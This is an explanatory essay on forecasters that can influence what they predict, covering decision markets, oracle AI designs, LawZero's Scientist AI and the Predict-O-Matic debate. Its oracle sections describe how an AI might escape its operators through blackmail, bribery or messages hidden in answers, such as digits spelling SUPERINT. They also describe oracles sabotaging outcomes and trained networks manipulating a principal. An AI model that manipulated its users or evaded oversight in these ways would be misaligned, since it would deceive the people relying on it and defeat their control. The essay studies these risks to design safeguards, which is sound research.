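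Sixteen years after *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with decision markets as generally hard. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats several remedies as interchangeable, including random choice, compensation for experts and competition between forecasters, but they are not interchangeable when a forecaster can act on the world.

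### Choosing at random

To remedy this, Chen and colleagues have the principal choose at random, giving every action some chance, and divide each score by the probability of the action he takes. If the manager hires the more promising of two developers 99% of the time, he multiplies scores on the other developer by 100 when he hires that one.

Dividing the score by the action's probability cancels the effect of the draw. An action with probability d is drawn a fraction d of the time, and the forecaster then receives her score on it divided by d. On average she receives the full score for every action, whatever the principal's probabilities are, so she gains nothing by changing them.

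In the hiring example, the trader now expects $22 for correcting A's forecast even though the manager will almost certainly hire B. Pushing B's forecast down to 69% now costs her about $31 on average because her lie about B counts.

This requires the manager to sometimes hire the developer he believes is worse, and Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to do so is not credible. He also risks large payments, and his possible loss grows without limit as either developer's chance of being hired approaches zero. If both markets open at 50% and he can afford to lose $10,000, he has to give each developer at least a 7% chance.

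Traders' losses grow in the same way, so traders would need large deposits or contracts with variable payouts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version in which people trade securities instead of reporting probabilities, with the same expected payoffs.

### Waiting for the draw

The proof assumes that traders can't change the chance of success under each action. Suppose instead that one trader can influence a certain event. The principal has a 1% chance of selecting a particular action, and the market forecast gives the event a 1% probability if that action is taken. The trader raises this forecast to 90%, waits for the random draw, and tries to cause the event if the action is selected.

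In 99 cases out of 100, the principal takes another action and cancels the forecaster's bet, and she spends nothing. In the remaining case, she causes the event, or at least makes it 90% likely. Her expected pay at that point is 100 times the usual $3,820, so the break-even cost of causing the event rises to $382,000.

An intervention that costs $10,000 would lose money in an ordinary market. Here she pays for it one time in a hundred, or $100 on average, which leaves an expected profit of about $3,720.

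| Chance of the action | What each score is multiplied by | Break-even cost of raising an event from 1% to 90% | Most the operator can lose on a forecast that opened at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $3,820 | $693 |
| 50% | 2 | $7,640 | $1,386 |
| 10% | 10 | $38,200 | $6,930 |
| 1% | 100 | $382,000 | $69,300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $3.8 million | $693,000 |

She also has a strong reason not to back out. If the principal draws the action and she does nothing, she expects to lose about $222,000 on her forecast of 90%, so once the draw is over she would spend up to about $605,000 to go ahead. The possible loss may deter her from betting at all, since the market should demand a deposit of about $229,000.

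Chen and colleagues prove that each of their decision markets corresponds to a set of separate prediction markets, one for each action, with the same expected scores. This equivalence no longer holds when traders have actuators. A trader who plans to cause an unlikely outcome in each of ten separate markets has to pay for ten interventions. In a decision market with ten actions, she can forecast an unlikely outcome for every action, then pay to cause only the one for the action that the principal draws. She expects $38,200 before costs in both cases.

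Absolute pay also rises a hundredfold, but from a much lower base. A forecaster who could have earned $56 by making a 1% event impossible would now earn $5,600 if the principal draws that action.

The principal could try to keep the draw secret until the outcome is known, but people usually notice whom a manager has hired. Lowering b to $10 would bring the break-even cost for the 1% action back to $3,820, but an honest trader would then earn only 22 cents for correcting the forecast on developer A.

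### Experts who care about the decision

Chen and colleagues also leave out anything that traders gain from the decision outside the market. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies this problem in a simpler setting, where the decision does not affect the outcome and everyone can observe the outcome afterwards. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is too likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback.

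Suppose the kickback is $200 and the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%. The forecaster believes it is 30%. Under the log rule with b = $1,000, reporting 40% costs him about $22 and earns him $200.

The mayor can fix this by subtracting $200 from the forecaster's pay whenever she rents the hall. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal works this way, paying a proper score minus the forecaster's own benefit from the decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as he can see afterwards which venue she chose.

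He might refuse to take part on these terms, since he could say nothing and hope that she rents the hall anyway. The cheapest rule that always keeps him willing pays him $200 if she chooses the park and nothing if she chooses the hall. But he then ends up with $200 whatever he reports, so the mayor has to pay extra to give him a reason to be accurate.

If the mayor doesn't know the exact size of the kickback, she can still limit the damage. Suppose she knows it is between $150 and $200, and subtracts $150. The forecaster can then gain at most $50 by lying, which is enough to make him report 40% when he believes anything above about 25%. Most of these lies do the mayor little harm, because the two venues are about equally good when the true probability is near 40%. A lie does more harm when the true probability is near 25%, and a larger b would prevent it.

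A trader who plans a surprise under one action has the same kind of interest in the decision, because she profits only if the principal takes that action. But the principal can't subtract a benefit he doesn't know about. Even when he knows an expert's interests, the subtraction leaves an ordinary proper score, which doesn't discourage an actuator.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's joint scoring rules allow the principal to take the best action every time. Two forecasters report on all the actions at once, without seeing each other's reports. The principal believes the more favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best on those forecasts. Each forecaster receives her score on that action minus her rival's, so one gains what the other loses.

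Steering the principal towards a predictable action is therefore no longer profitable. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose both forecasters say that the better action has a 20% chance of success. The principal then takes the other action, both forecasters predict its outcome correctly, and neither earns anything. If one forecaster reports the true chance of 50%, the principal takes the better action and that forecaster wins about $223 from the other.

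Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If one forecaster overstates the value of a bad action so much that the principal takes it, the other can outscore it by reporting the truth. Hudson proves that honest reporting by both is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and both forecasters describe it accurately. Hudson also proves that no symmetric scoring rule outside this zero-sum family can achieve this.

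Forecasts for the other actions may still be inaccurate, but not wildly. If a forecaster is badly wrong about an action, her rival can gain by making that action look good enough for the principal to choose. A principal who wants honest forecasts for more actions can choose at random among those he finds acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires him to risk a catastrophic action.

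The actions also have to be specific. Hudson imagines a diner who asks about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecaster could still push him towards a cheap meal by predicting that he won't enjoy his lunch. The diner can consider every dish by repeatedly splitting the options in half, so a million options would take about 20 comparisons.

### When one forecaster knows more

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose developer A has a 75% chance of finishing on time and B has an 80% chance. One forecaster knows this, while her rival is right about B but thinks A's chance is 50%. If she is honest, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because the two forecasters agree about B. If she says A has an 81% chance, the manager hires A and she wins about $120 on average, because her report is only 6 points too high, while her rival's is 25 points too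 low.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated principal usually chose the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately designed the training to reward the networks for influencing this choice.

Networks that trained alone learned to manipulate the principal. They became the most accurate about whichever action the principal chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's results stopped improving at about that point. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the principal's results both kept rising.

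In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that already manipulated the principal. Zero-sum training against a slightly different forecast from the same network removed the manipulation faster than just ending the reward for influence.

Encouragingly, the slight differences between forecasts show that the method can tolerate small disagreements. But the differences came from randomly switching off parts of one network, so neither forecaster had a lasting advantage like the one in the hiring example. The networks also had no actuators, so they could influence which action the principal took but not what happened afterwards.

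### A secret plan against a rival

Zero-sum pay is relative pay that uses the rival's forecast as the reference. If a forecaster secretly makes an event 90% likely while her rival gives it a 1% chance, she wins about $3,820 from him on average, before costs. Hudson's theorem doesn't rule this out, because once she has made her plan, only she knows the true probability.

The rule of believing the more favourable forecast makes this worse. Suppose a disaster can happen only if the principal takes a certain action. A forecaster who can cause the disaster honestly reports a 90% chance of it, and her rival reports 1%. The principal believes the rival and takes the action, and the first forecaster causes the disaster. The rule is meant to stop a liar from blocking a good action, but it also makes the principal ignore a true warning.

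For two forecasters, Hudson shows that the principal can use the average of their forecasts instead, if he ranks actions by expected utility or in a similarly consistent way. If she reported honestly, the average here would be about 45%, which would deter most principals and void her bet. But if the principal accepts risks of up to 10%, she can report 19% to bring the average to exactly 10%. He then goes ahead, she makes the disaster 90% likely as planned, and she still wins about $2,630.

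Suppose the rival knows that she can raise the event's probability from 1% to 90% and what this would cost her, but not whether she will do it. If he always reports 90%, she can leave the event alone, report 1% and win about $2,225. If he always reports 1%, she causes the event. In equilibrium she therefore causes it some of the time, and he reports the average probability. The table gives the result when the principal goes ahead whatever the two report.

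| Cost of the intervention | How often she intervenes | Rival's forecast | Her average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 44% | 40% | $455 |
| $1,000 | 21% | 19% | $174 |
| $3,000 | 1.7% | 2.5% | $6 |
| More than $3,820 | Never | 1% | $0 |

A suspicious rival takes away most of her profit but does not change the break-even cost. When the intervention is cheap, she still carries it out nearly half the time. The rival loses about $500 on average in the first row, so he would want a fee to take part.

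A forecaster would make no profit if a rival knew exactly what she was going to do. Hudson's experiments approximate this by generating both forecasts with the same network. Two copies with the same information should produce the same plans, but this protection disappears if only one can act or if one gets information the other doesn't.

### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

Conditional forecasts also protect the principal only against the outcomes he asks about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. The company values the results at 10 for exceeding the target, 9 for meeting it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major failure. The forecasts are as follows.

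| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| New software | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

The old software is slightly better. But if the company asks only about "failure" and assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, the old software appears to be worth 7.1 and the new software about 7.8. The company will then wrongly choose the new software, even if every forecast is honest.

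Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can reliably get a single forecaster to choose the right categories of outcomes, so their solution again uses two forecasters. The first proposes a list of outcomes, and the second may split any of them further. Both have a reason to keep the list simple, but if a split changes the company's decision, the second forecaster wins a large bonus paid by the first. The first therefore merges outcomes only when the differences between them wouldn't change the decision.

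They assume that both forecasters have the same beliefs, so a secret plan is again a problem. If only the first forecaster knows that she plans to cause a side effect, the second doesn't expect it and has no reason to list it.

### Paying for the principal's success

The principal can pay the forecaster in proportion to how well things turn out, instead of scoring the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that this gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the best action. It gives the forecaster no reason to make the numbers in the forecast accurate, though, because any forecast that leads to the same action earns the same pay.

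Boeken and colleagues fix this with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. Otherwise, the forecaster might recommend a worse action because it is easier to predict.

Suppose the manager values a project at $1,000 if it finishes on time and at nothing if it finishes late. Developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and developer B has an 80% chance, so their expected values differ by $100. The manager pays the forecaster $1,000 if the project finishes on time, plus an accuracy bonus of up to $90 based on the quadratic score. She expects to earn about $876 if she is honest and about $771 if she lies to get A hired. Dividing all the payments by the same number wouldn't change her incentives.

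Their proof assumes that the forecaster influences the result only through the manager's decision, but in this example the payment also works well when she can affect the result directly. She would earn about $214 more if she made B certain to finish on time, and $786 less if she made B certain to fail and correctly predicted it. With only two outcomes, this payment rule is one of the principal-aligned rules that Shi and colleagues describe.

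With more outcomes, her interests no longer align perfectly with the manager's. She might gain by harming him slightly if that made the result much easier to predict. But she can gain at most $90 in accuracy pay, so she would never reduce his expected value by more than that.

Boeken and colleagues' scheme is least useful when the decision is close. If the manager thinks the developers' chances may differ by only one percentage point, the accuracy bonus has to stay below $10. If the difference could be zero, no bonus is safe. The bonus also has to depend on absolute accuracy, because paying only for improvements on an earlier forecast would bring back the reward for surprises.

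The manager must also be able to measure what he values. Hudson objects that people often can't specify this fully, and that an outcome may change what they want or their ability to report it. If the forecaster's pay depends on how satisfied the manager says he is, she may find it easier to influence the manager than to improve the project.

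## Oracle AI designs and the actions they leave open

A principal can limit what the forecaster can do instead of adjusting its pay. An oracle AI is meant only to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). An oracle has no trading account, can't hire anyone and can't warm a thermometer. It can influence the world only through its user, according to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), and the user is free to ignore it. Researchers hoped that a very capable oracle could help them work out how to build safe AI agents.

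An oracle can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, cite the 2012 paper on how an oracle might get its users to release it, using methods such as blackmail, bribery, feigned benevolence and answers with subtle side effects. In informal role-playing experiments, people playing the oracle persuaded their supervisors to release it surprisingly often.

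Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns its highest reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would lead to its escape. They propose two designs meant to be safe even then, but both rely on the oracle being unable to affect anything except through its answer.

### An answer that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a user asks for a company's profit next year. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. In 99 cases out of 100, the operators give the oracle zero reward and switch it off before reading the answer. In the remaining case, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the profit figure and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

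The oracle gives its forecast before a draw decides whether anyone will read it. It can earn a reward only if nobody does, so it does best to answer as if the forecast will go unread. It therefore gains nothing from a forecast that would frighten depositors into a bank run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number between 0 and 25. If people read it, the profit became 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but it kept making errors when people did. For a company that would make 6 if the forecast went unread, it learned to forecast 6, and the company made 7.8 when people read that forecast. The only forecast that would have matched the profit after people read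 it was 10.5, the fixed point.

A counterfactual oracle estimates the chance of a disaster if nobody receives its warning, so its forecast can prove false when people act on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants this kind of error.

The design restricts which questions are worth asking. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer is erased, or the prediction can't be scored. The operators must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if 1% are erased, it needs about a hundred questions for each one it learns from.

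### The same oracle with an actuator

If the counterfactual oracle is also able to trade or send emails, it can raise its score by using those actions to change the outcome in the erased episodes. It still can't raise its score by influencing readers with its answers.

If the oracle is still running after the draw, it can tell that its answer has been erased, because the operators otherwise switch it off straight away. It can therefore wait for the erasure before acting. If it has to act before the draw, it spends effort on the intervention every time but benefits only one time in a hundred.

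The table shows the most the oracle could spend on making an event certain without a net loss, under the log score with b = $1,000 and a 1% chance of erasure.

| Event and pay | If it acts after an erasure | If it acts before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance, absolute pay | $673 | $6.73 |
| 1% chance, absolute pay | $56 | $0.56 |
| 1% chance, pay relative to a forecast of 1% | $4,605 | $46 |

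The figures in the middle column are the same as for a forecaster whose answers are never erased, so erasure does not change the break-even cost of acting. If the oracle spends its owner's money and optimizes only its score, acting costs it almost nothing, and even 56 cents is enough to make acting worthwhile.

For the last row, suppose users ask a thousand such questions. An oracle that acts only after erasures reports 100% every time, because it is scored only when it is going to cause the event. In about ten episodes, it causes the event and gets a perfect score. In the other 990, people read that the event is certain, but it happens only about ten times. An auditor who saw only the scores would conclude that the oracle's forecasts were perfect, while its users would soon stop trusting it.

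An oracle that has to act before the draw has a hundredth of the incentive to cause the event, but it may do far more damage. If causing the event costs $20, the oracle gains by doing so in all thousand episodes. The forecasts that people read are then correct, and nothing in the record looks wrong.

The operators could switch the oracle off after every answer, erased or not, and calculate its score later. That would stop it from acting after an erasure, but not from acting while it prepares the answer or from leaving instructions for people or other programs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant with no real erasures, in which the oracle plans its answer for an imagined world where nobody reads it. If that oracle had an actuator, it could plan an intervention for the imagined world and carry it out in the real one whenever it answers a question.

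An actuator also makes the choice of scoring rule matter more. Let F be the outcome and o the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the rule −(F − o)² as equivalent to 2oF − o², because the two differ only by F², which the oracle can't influence, but an oracle with an actuator can. Suppose a company's profit has an expected value of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. An honest oracle has an expected score of −4 under the first rule and 36 under the second. If it bankrupts the company, so that the profit is certain to be zero, it scores 0 under both. Bankruptcy therefore raises its expected score by 4 under the first rule and lowers it by 36 under the second. The second rule is one of Shi and colleagues' principal-aligned rules, for a principal who wants high profits. If F were the number of casualties in a war, the same rule would reward the oracle for causing more of them.

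### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no". For broader questions, the operators estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. A limit of 5 bits, for example, permits 32 different answers.

The operators have to give the oracle its whole reward for each answer before asking the next question. Otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, for example, the operators might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. This is safe only if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

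Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one earns its reward when people read its answer, so it can gain from their reaction. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle names the one whose shares will do best next week. With 100 companies, it gets 1 point if its choice comes first, 0 if it comes last, and proportionate amounts in between. Suppose the honest choice would come about 20th, which earns 0.81. A rarely traded company would come 60th if nobody mentioned it, but if the oracle named it and its users all bought shares, it would come first and earn the oracle the full point.

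Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. They note that the worst questions are those where an unlikely possibility becomes likely as soon as the oracle names it. Users need some knowledge of the subject to recognize these questions, and they are asking because they lack it.

The list does not stop an oracle from using actuators. An oracle that can trade could name any small company and buy its shares until they come first, earning the reward in every episode instead of one in a hundred. In another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle chooses a research project to fund. They suggest funding its choice along with a random project and rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. An oracle with an actuator could earn this reward by sabotaging the random project.

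### The perverse donor

Another of Armstrong's examples shows how far a forecast can move events when people react to it. A rich donor is willing to give a charity up to £2 million and has already written a cheque for £1 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount. Whatever the answer, the donor tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than the charity predicted.

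The only prediction that can come true is zero, and the charity then gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1, the only correct prediction is the full £2 million. The donor's £1 reaction determines the outcome, regardless of the amount on the original cheque.

A counterfactual oracle would work well here. It would predict £1 million, the amount the donor would give if nobody heard the prediction, and the donor would then write a cheque for £999,999. An oracle designed to give only exactly correct predictions would cost the charity almost £1 million to avoid an error of £1.

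Armstrong concedes that few donors behave like this, but he thinks large effects are plausible when a forecast suggests a new course of action. Suppose a company with a steady profit of $100,000 asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that the business is doomed and close it. If the answer is $10 million, she may cancel everything except the one risky project that could earn that much. Either forecast might then come true.

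In his strangest version, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell SUPERINT when they are split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and read as positions in the alphabet. The owner reads the message, builds a superintelligence and makes exactly that profit. Limiting the AI to a short list of answers would prevent this, because a 14-digit number carries about 47 bits and a choice from a short list carries far fewer. But the list would probably still include zero, and a prediction of zero profit is enough to close the company.

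An oracle could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts even if nobody designed it to look for them. Armstrong worries that an AI could gradually learn which ordinary forecasts tend to confirm themselves, then move on to more unusual ones.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes a different approach, which is to remove the AI's motive to influence events. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI that explains the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that an oracle rewarded for long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable.

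Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since developed the design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the things a system can do. The aim is to maximize intelligence while limiting the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train the question-answering part, now called the Predictor.

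The training data keep facts separate from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The data record only that the company said so on a certain date. Whether the product is safe becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from everything else in the data. This separation is meant to stop the Predictor from adopting the goals and deceptions it reads about.

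The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from the data and a prior that favours short theories. Bengio and his co-authors argued in 2025 that this makes hidden goals less likely, because a theory that needs 10 extra bits to describe an agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a long-running plan.

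Above all, training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the danger to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. To avoid this, the developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of past data. They must not release several versions and keep whichever proves most accurate, because that version might have become accurate by influencing events. They can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

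### What LawZero has proved

Bengio and Richardson's team illustrate the requirement with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. When the Predictor's published forecast of an upward move is between 25% and 75%, the chance of that move equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor that preferred 5 could steer the number towards it by forecasting 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

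A Predictor with no stake in the outcome should treat mirror-image futures alike. If it forecasts 75% at −3, it has to forecast 25% at +3. It therefore can't steer towards 5 from every starting point, because that would require forecasting 75% at both −3 and +3. According to the paper, it could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

The team prove that the Bayesian posterior always has this symmetry. A real Predictor only approximates the posterior and will make asymmetric errors, so they require the training process, rather than the Predictor itself, to have the symmetry. Training could therefore still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident.

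The paper's main theorem caps the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor at C × R. If all possible Predictors are sorted into bands by how well they fit the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most 0.1%.

The proof is short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The team argue that C is small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, and that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To let the chatbot harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were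 independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

They offer this only as an illustration, and the assumption that the errors are independent is optimistic. A Predictor with a single blind spot, such as harm that builds up slowly, would make all 10,000 errors together. They also say that neither C nor R can be computed in practice, though finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would show that R is not small.

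The argument is weakest for harms that take only one or two errors. A bank run might follow from one published forecast, and the Paris bets could be won by warming one thermometer. The theorem still holds for such events, but there is much less reason to think R is small.

### Checking answers before release

An honest forecast can still do harm, so Scientist AI also includes a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the chance of some harmful event if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the user receives only the word "noprediction".

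The guardrail measures the increase in risk as a ratio of odds, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as one from 1% to 9%. This makes it sensitive to rare disasters, but small increases can add up. If each answer is allowed to raise the odds of a disaster by 10%, fifty answers could take its probability from 1% to about 54%. The team leave the problem of dividing a total risk budget among the answers to future work.

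The code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, also handles cases where several forecasts would be self-fulfilling. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, it can use a written rule that anyone can inspect to publish the 10% forecast rather than the 90% one, provided someone has listed bank runs as a harm.

### When the forecasts guide an agent

Bengio and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that it would be easy to turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. They advise against this where the aim is a purely non-agentic system. But they also want the system to check the actions of AI agents. In an example from *AI Safety*, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

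Such a system can carry out a tail intervention even if its Predictor has no goals. Suppose a trading agent is told to make money and can buy the Paris temperature contracts for $119. It asks the Predictor about two plans. If it buys the contracts and waits, the chance of winning $21,517 is about 0.55%, so it roughly breaks even. If it also pays someone $300 to warm the thermometer, the chance is 50%, and the expected profit is about $10,300. The Predictor gives its true estimate for both plans. The agent chooses the second because its goal is profit, and a more accurate Predictor would only help it find such plans.

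The guardrail would block the plan if its designers had listed false weather readings as a harm or used a broader description that covers them. Bengio and Richardson's team treat the choice of harms as a hard question and don't resolve it. They also say their proof doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor.

A good forecast of harm helps only if the agent uses it properly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using ordinary language models as both agents and forecasters. Their main comparison used four models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. When the agents could ask for a forecast but were free to ignore it, the safety score for office work rose for two models and fell for the other two. The agents usually changed their action after seeing a forecast, but the change often made them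 no safer.

Blocking actions that had bad forecasts improved safety in the office tasks for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. But the share of household tasks that the agents completed safely rose for only one model, from 20% to 33%, and fell for the other three. Blocking also made the models process about six times as much text in the office tasks and three times as much in the household tasks.

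Zhao and colleagues found that the forecasters missed many risky actions and did worse the further ahead they had to predict. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come just from making the agent stop and reconsider. A Predictor trained as LawZero proposes might forecast better than these models, but better forecasts alone wouldn't make an agent use them well.

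### The objection that useful systems get tools

All three designs face the same practical objection. An AI that can search the web, run code and place orders is more useful than one that can only answer questions, so people will connect it to those tools. An oracle that is safe only without them may therefore not stay safe for long. Bengio et al. observed in 2025 that the leading companies were already concentrating on agents.

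One reply is that an AI can be very useful even if it only answers questions. Bengio and his co-authors argue that a system can help design experiments by forecasting how much each one would reduce uncertainty, and people can then run the best one. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* focuses on oracles for mathematics, where tools matter less. This reply is convincing for research, but not for work such as trading or running a company's computers, where most of the value comes from acting quickly.

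LawZero proposes giving the system tools but keeping them in the scaffold, where people can read the code and the Predictor can veto an action. This is better than giving the tools to a model whose goals nobody knows. But if the scaffold is built to maximise trading profit, that goal could lead it to warm a thermometer to win a bet. People could see the reason in the code, but only the veto could block the action.

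A third reply is that others will build agents whatever LawZero does, and those agents will need an independent check. That is a good reason to develop the Predictor, though it means giving up the original idea of an AI that can't act.

Operators can also limit which tools a system has. A system that forecasts the weather needs to read the station's data, but it doesn't need to send messages or spend money. Tools that only bring in information improve the forecast and give the system little ability to act on the world, although even a web search sends a query that someone else may read. The dangerous combination is a system that earns money or a higher score when an event happens and also has a tool that can influence the event or its resolution source. An operator can check for this combination before switching the system on, without knowing the system's goals.

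## Predict-O-Matic and training for accuracy

A forecasting system may not try to cause an event even if doing so would raise its score and it has the means to. A weather model could improve its record by paying someone to warm a thermometer, but it won't look for such plans unless its training or instructions lead it to. Developers train most forecasting models to be accurate, so it matters whether that kind of training can teach a model to influence the events it predicts.

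### The parable

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine whose only job is to predict accurately. Nuño Sempere quotes its main passages in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. In one, the narrator worries that the machine, which is rewarded for absolute accuracy, will make the world easier to predict. The narrator keeps thinking of an image from Orwell's *1984*, since "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome". Another passage raises the opposite worry about prediction markets, which pay traders for being more accurate than others. Anyone who can cause unexpected events then has a reason to do so, whether by assassinating someone, ruining their own company or flooding the streets with jelly beans.

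Sempere looked for real cases of both. His only example of a forecaster making the world more predictable is the spread of fixed surnames, which states promoted so that officials could tax and conscript people. Other examples are less certain. A forecast of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 proved far too high, perhaps partly because it alarmed governments into acting. Overconfident forecasts of a Clinton victory in 2016 may have lowered turnout and made her lose the election, though this is speculation. Sempere also suspects that some people in a contest about scientific replications agreed to forecast something unlikely to win prizes. The organisers found a coordinated attack that made up about a third of the responses in one round.

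People did the reacting or the scheming in all of these cases. None involves a program that learned to interfere because interfering made it more accurate.

### Does a predictor know about itself?

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that a predictor wouldn't look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Machine learning programs treat data about themselves like any other data, and nothing in the model marks one object in the world as "me". Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who thinks a share is overpriced and will still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises the column will make investors sell, and looks instead for a fixed point, a forecast that will still be accurate once investors have reacted to it. A program that only turns data into predictions doesn't take this extra step, and it can't consult its own forecast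 before making it.

Maxwell offered $100 to the first person who could explain clearly what might go wrong. Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. If the data force a predictor to represent its own behaviour, the simpler model reuses the machinery that makes its predictions instead of storing a second copy, and so treats the predictor in its picture of the world as itself. Maxwell objected that a compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own source code, and the two never agreed.

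Demski pointed out that a forecast can become self-fulfilling without such self-knowledge. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next answers make the behaviour more regular still.

Vanessa Kosoy gave a numerical example of a similar drift. In each round a machine predicts A or B. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine assumes that A has some fixed chance, estimates it from past rounds, and predicts A that often. Kosoy argues that it must end up always predicting B, because a forecast of A sometimes leads to B but a forecast of B never leads to A. This could take a very long time. A machine that starts by predicting A half the time and gives every past round equal weight would,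 on average, still predict A about 44% of the time after a million rounds. If it instead moved its estimate 1% of the way towards each new result, it would predict A about 18% of the time after 10,000 rounds.

Lukas Finnveden replied that he and Maxwell were imagining different kinds of training. Maxwell had in mind training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, which no prediction can change. Finnveden was thinking of developers who have a machine forecast the future, then adjust it according to what happens. That process can favour forecasts that make themselves come true. Maxwell accepted this for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Finnveden added that developers might train a machine this way while believing they were only fitting it to data.

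The training method also affects which forecast the machine settles on. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates each adjustment as if the machine's forecast had no effect on the outcome. In the example where an event has a 40% chance without a forecast, readers move its probability halfway towards any forecast they see. Gradient descent keeps moving the forecast towards what happens, so it settles at 40%, the fixed point. An algorithm that tries different forecasts and keeps those with the best log score settles at about 18%. Finnveden expected trial and error to find fixed points, but with probability forecasts and a log score it usually finds a forecast that scores better than the fixed point.

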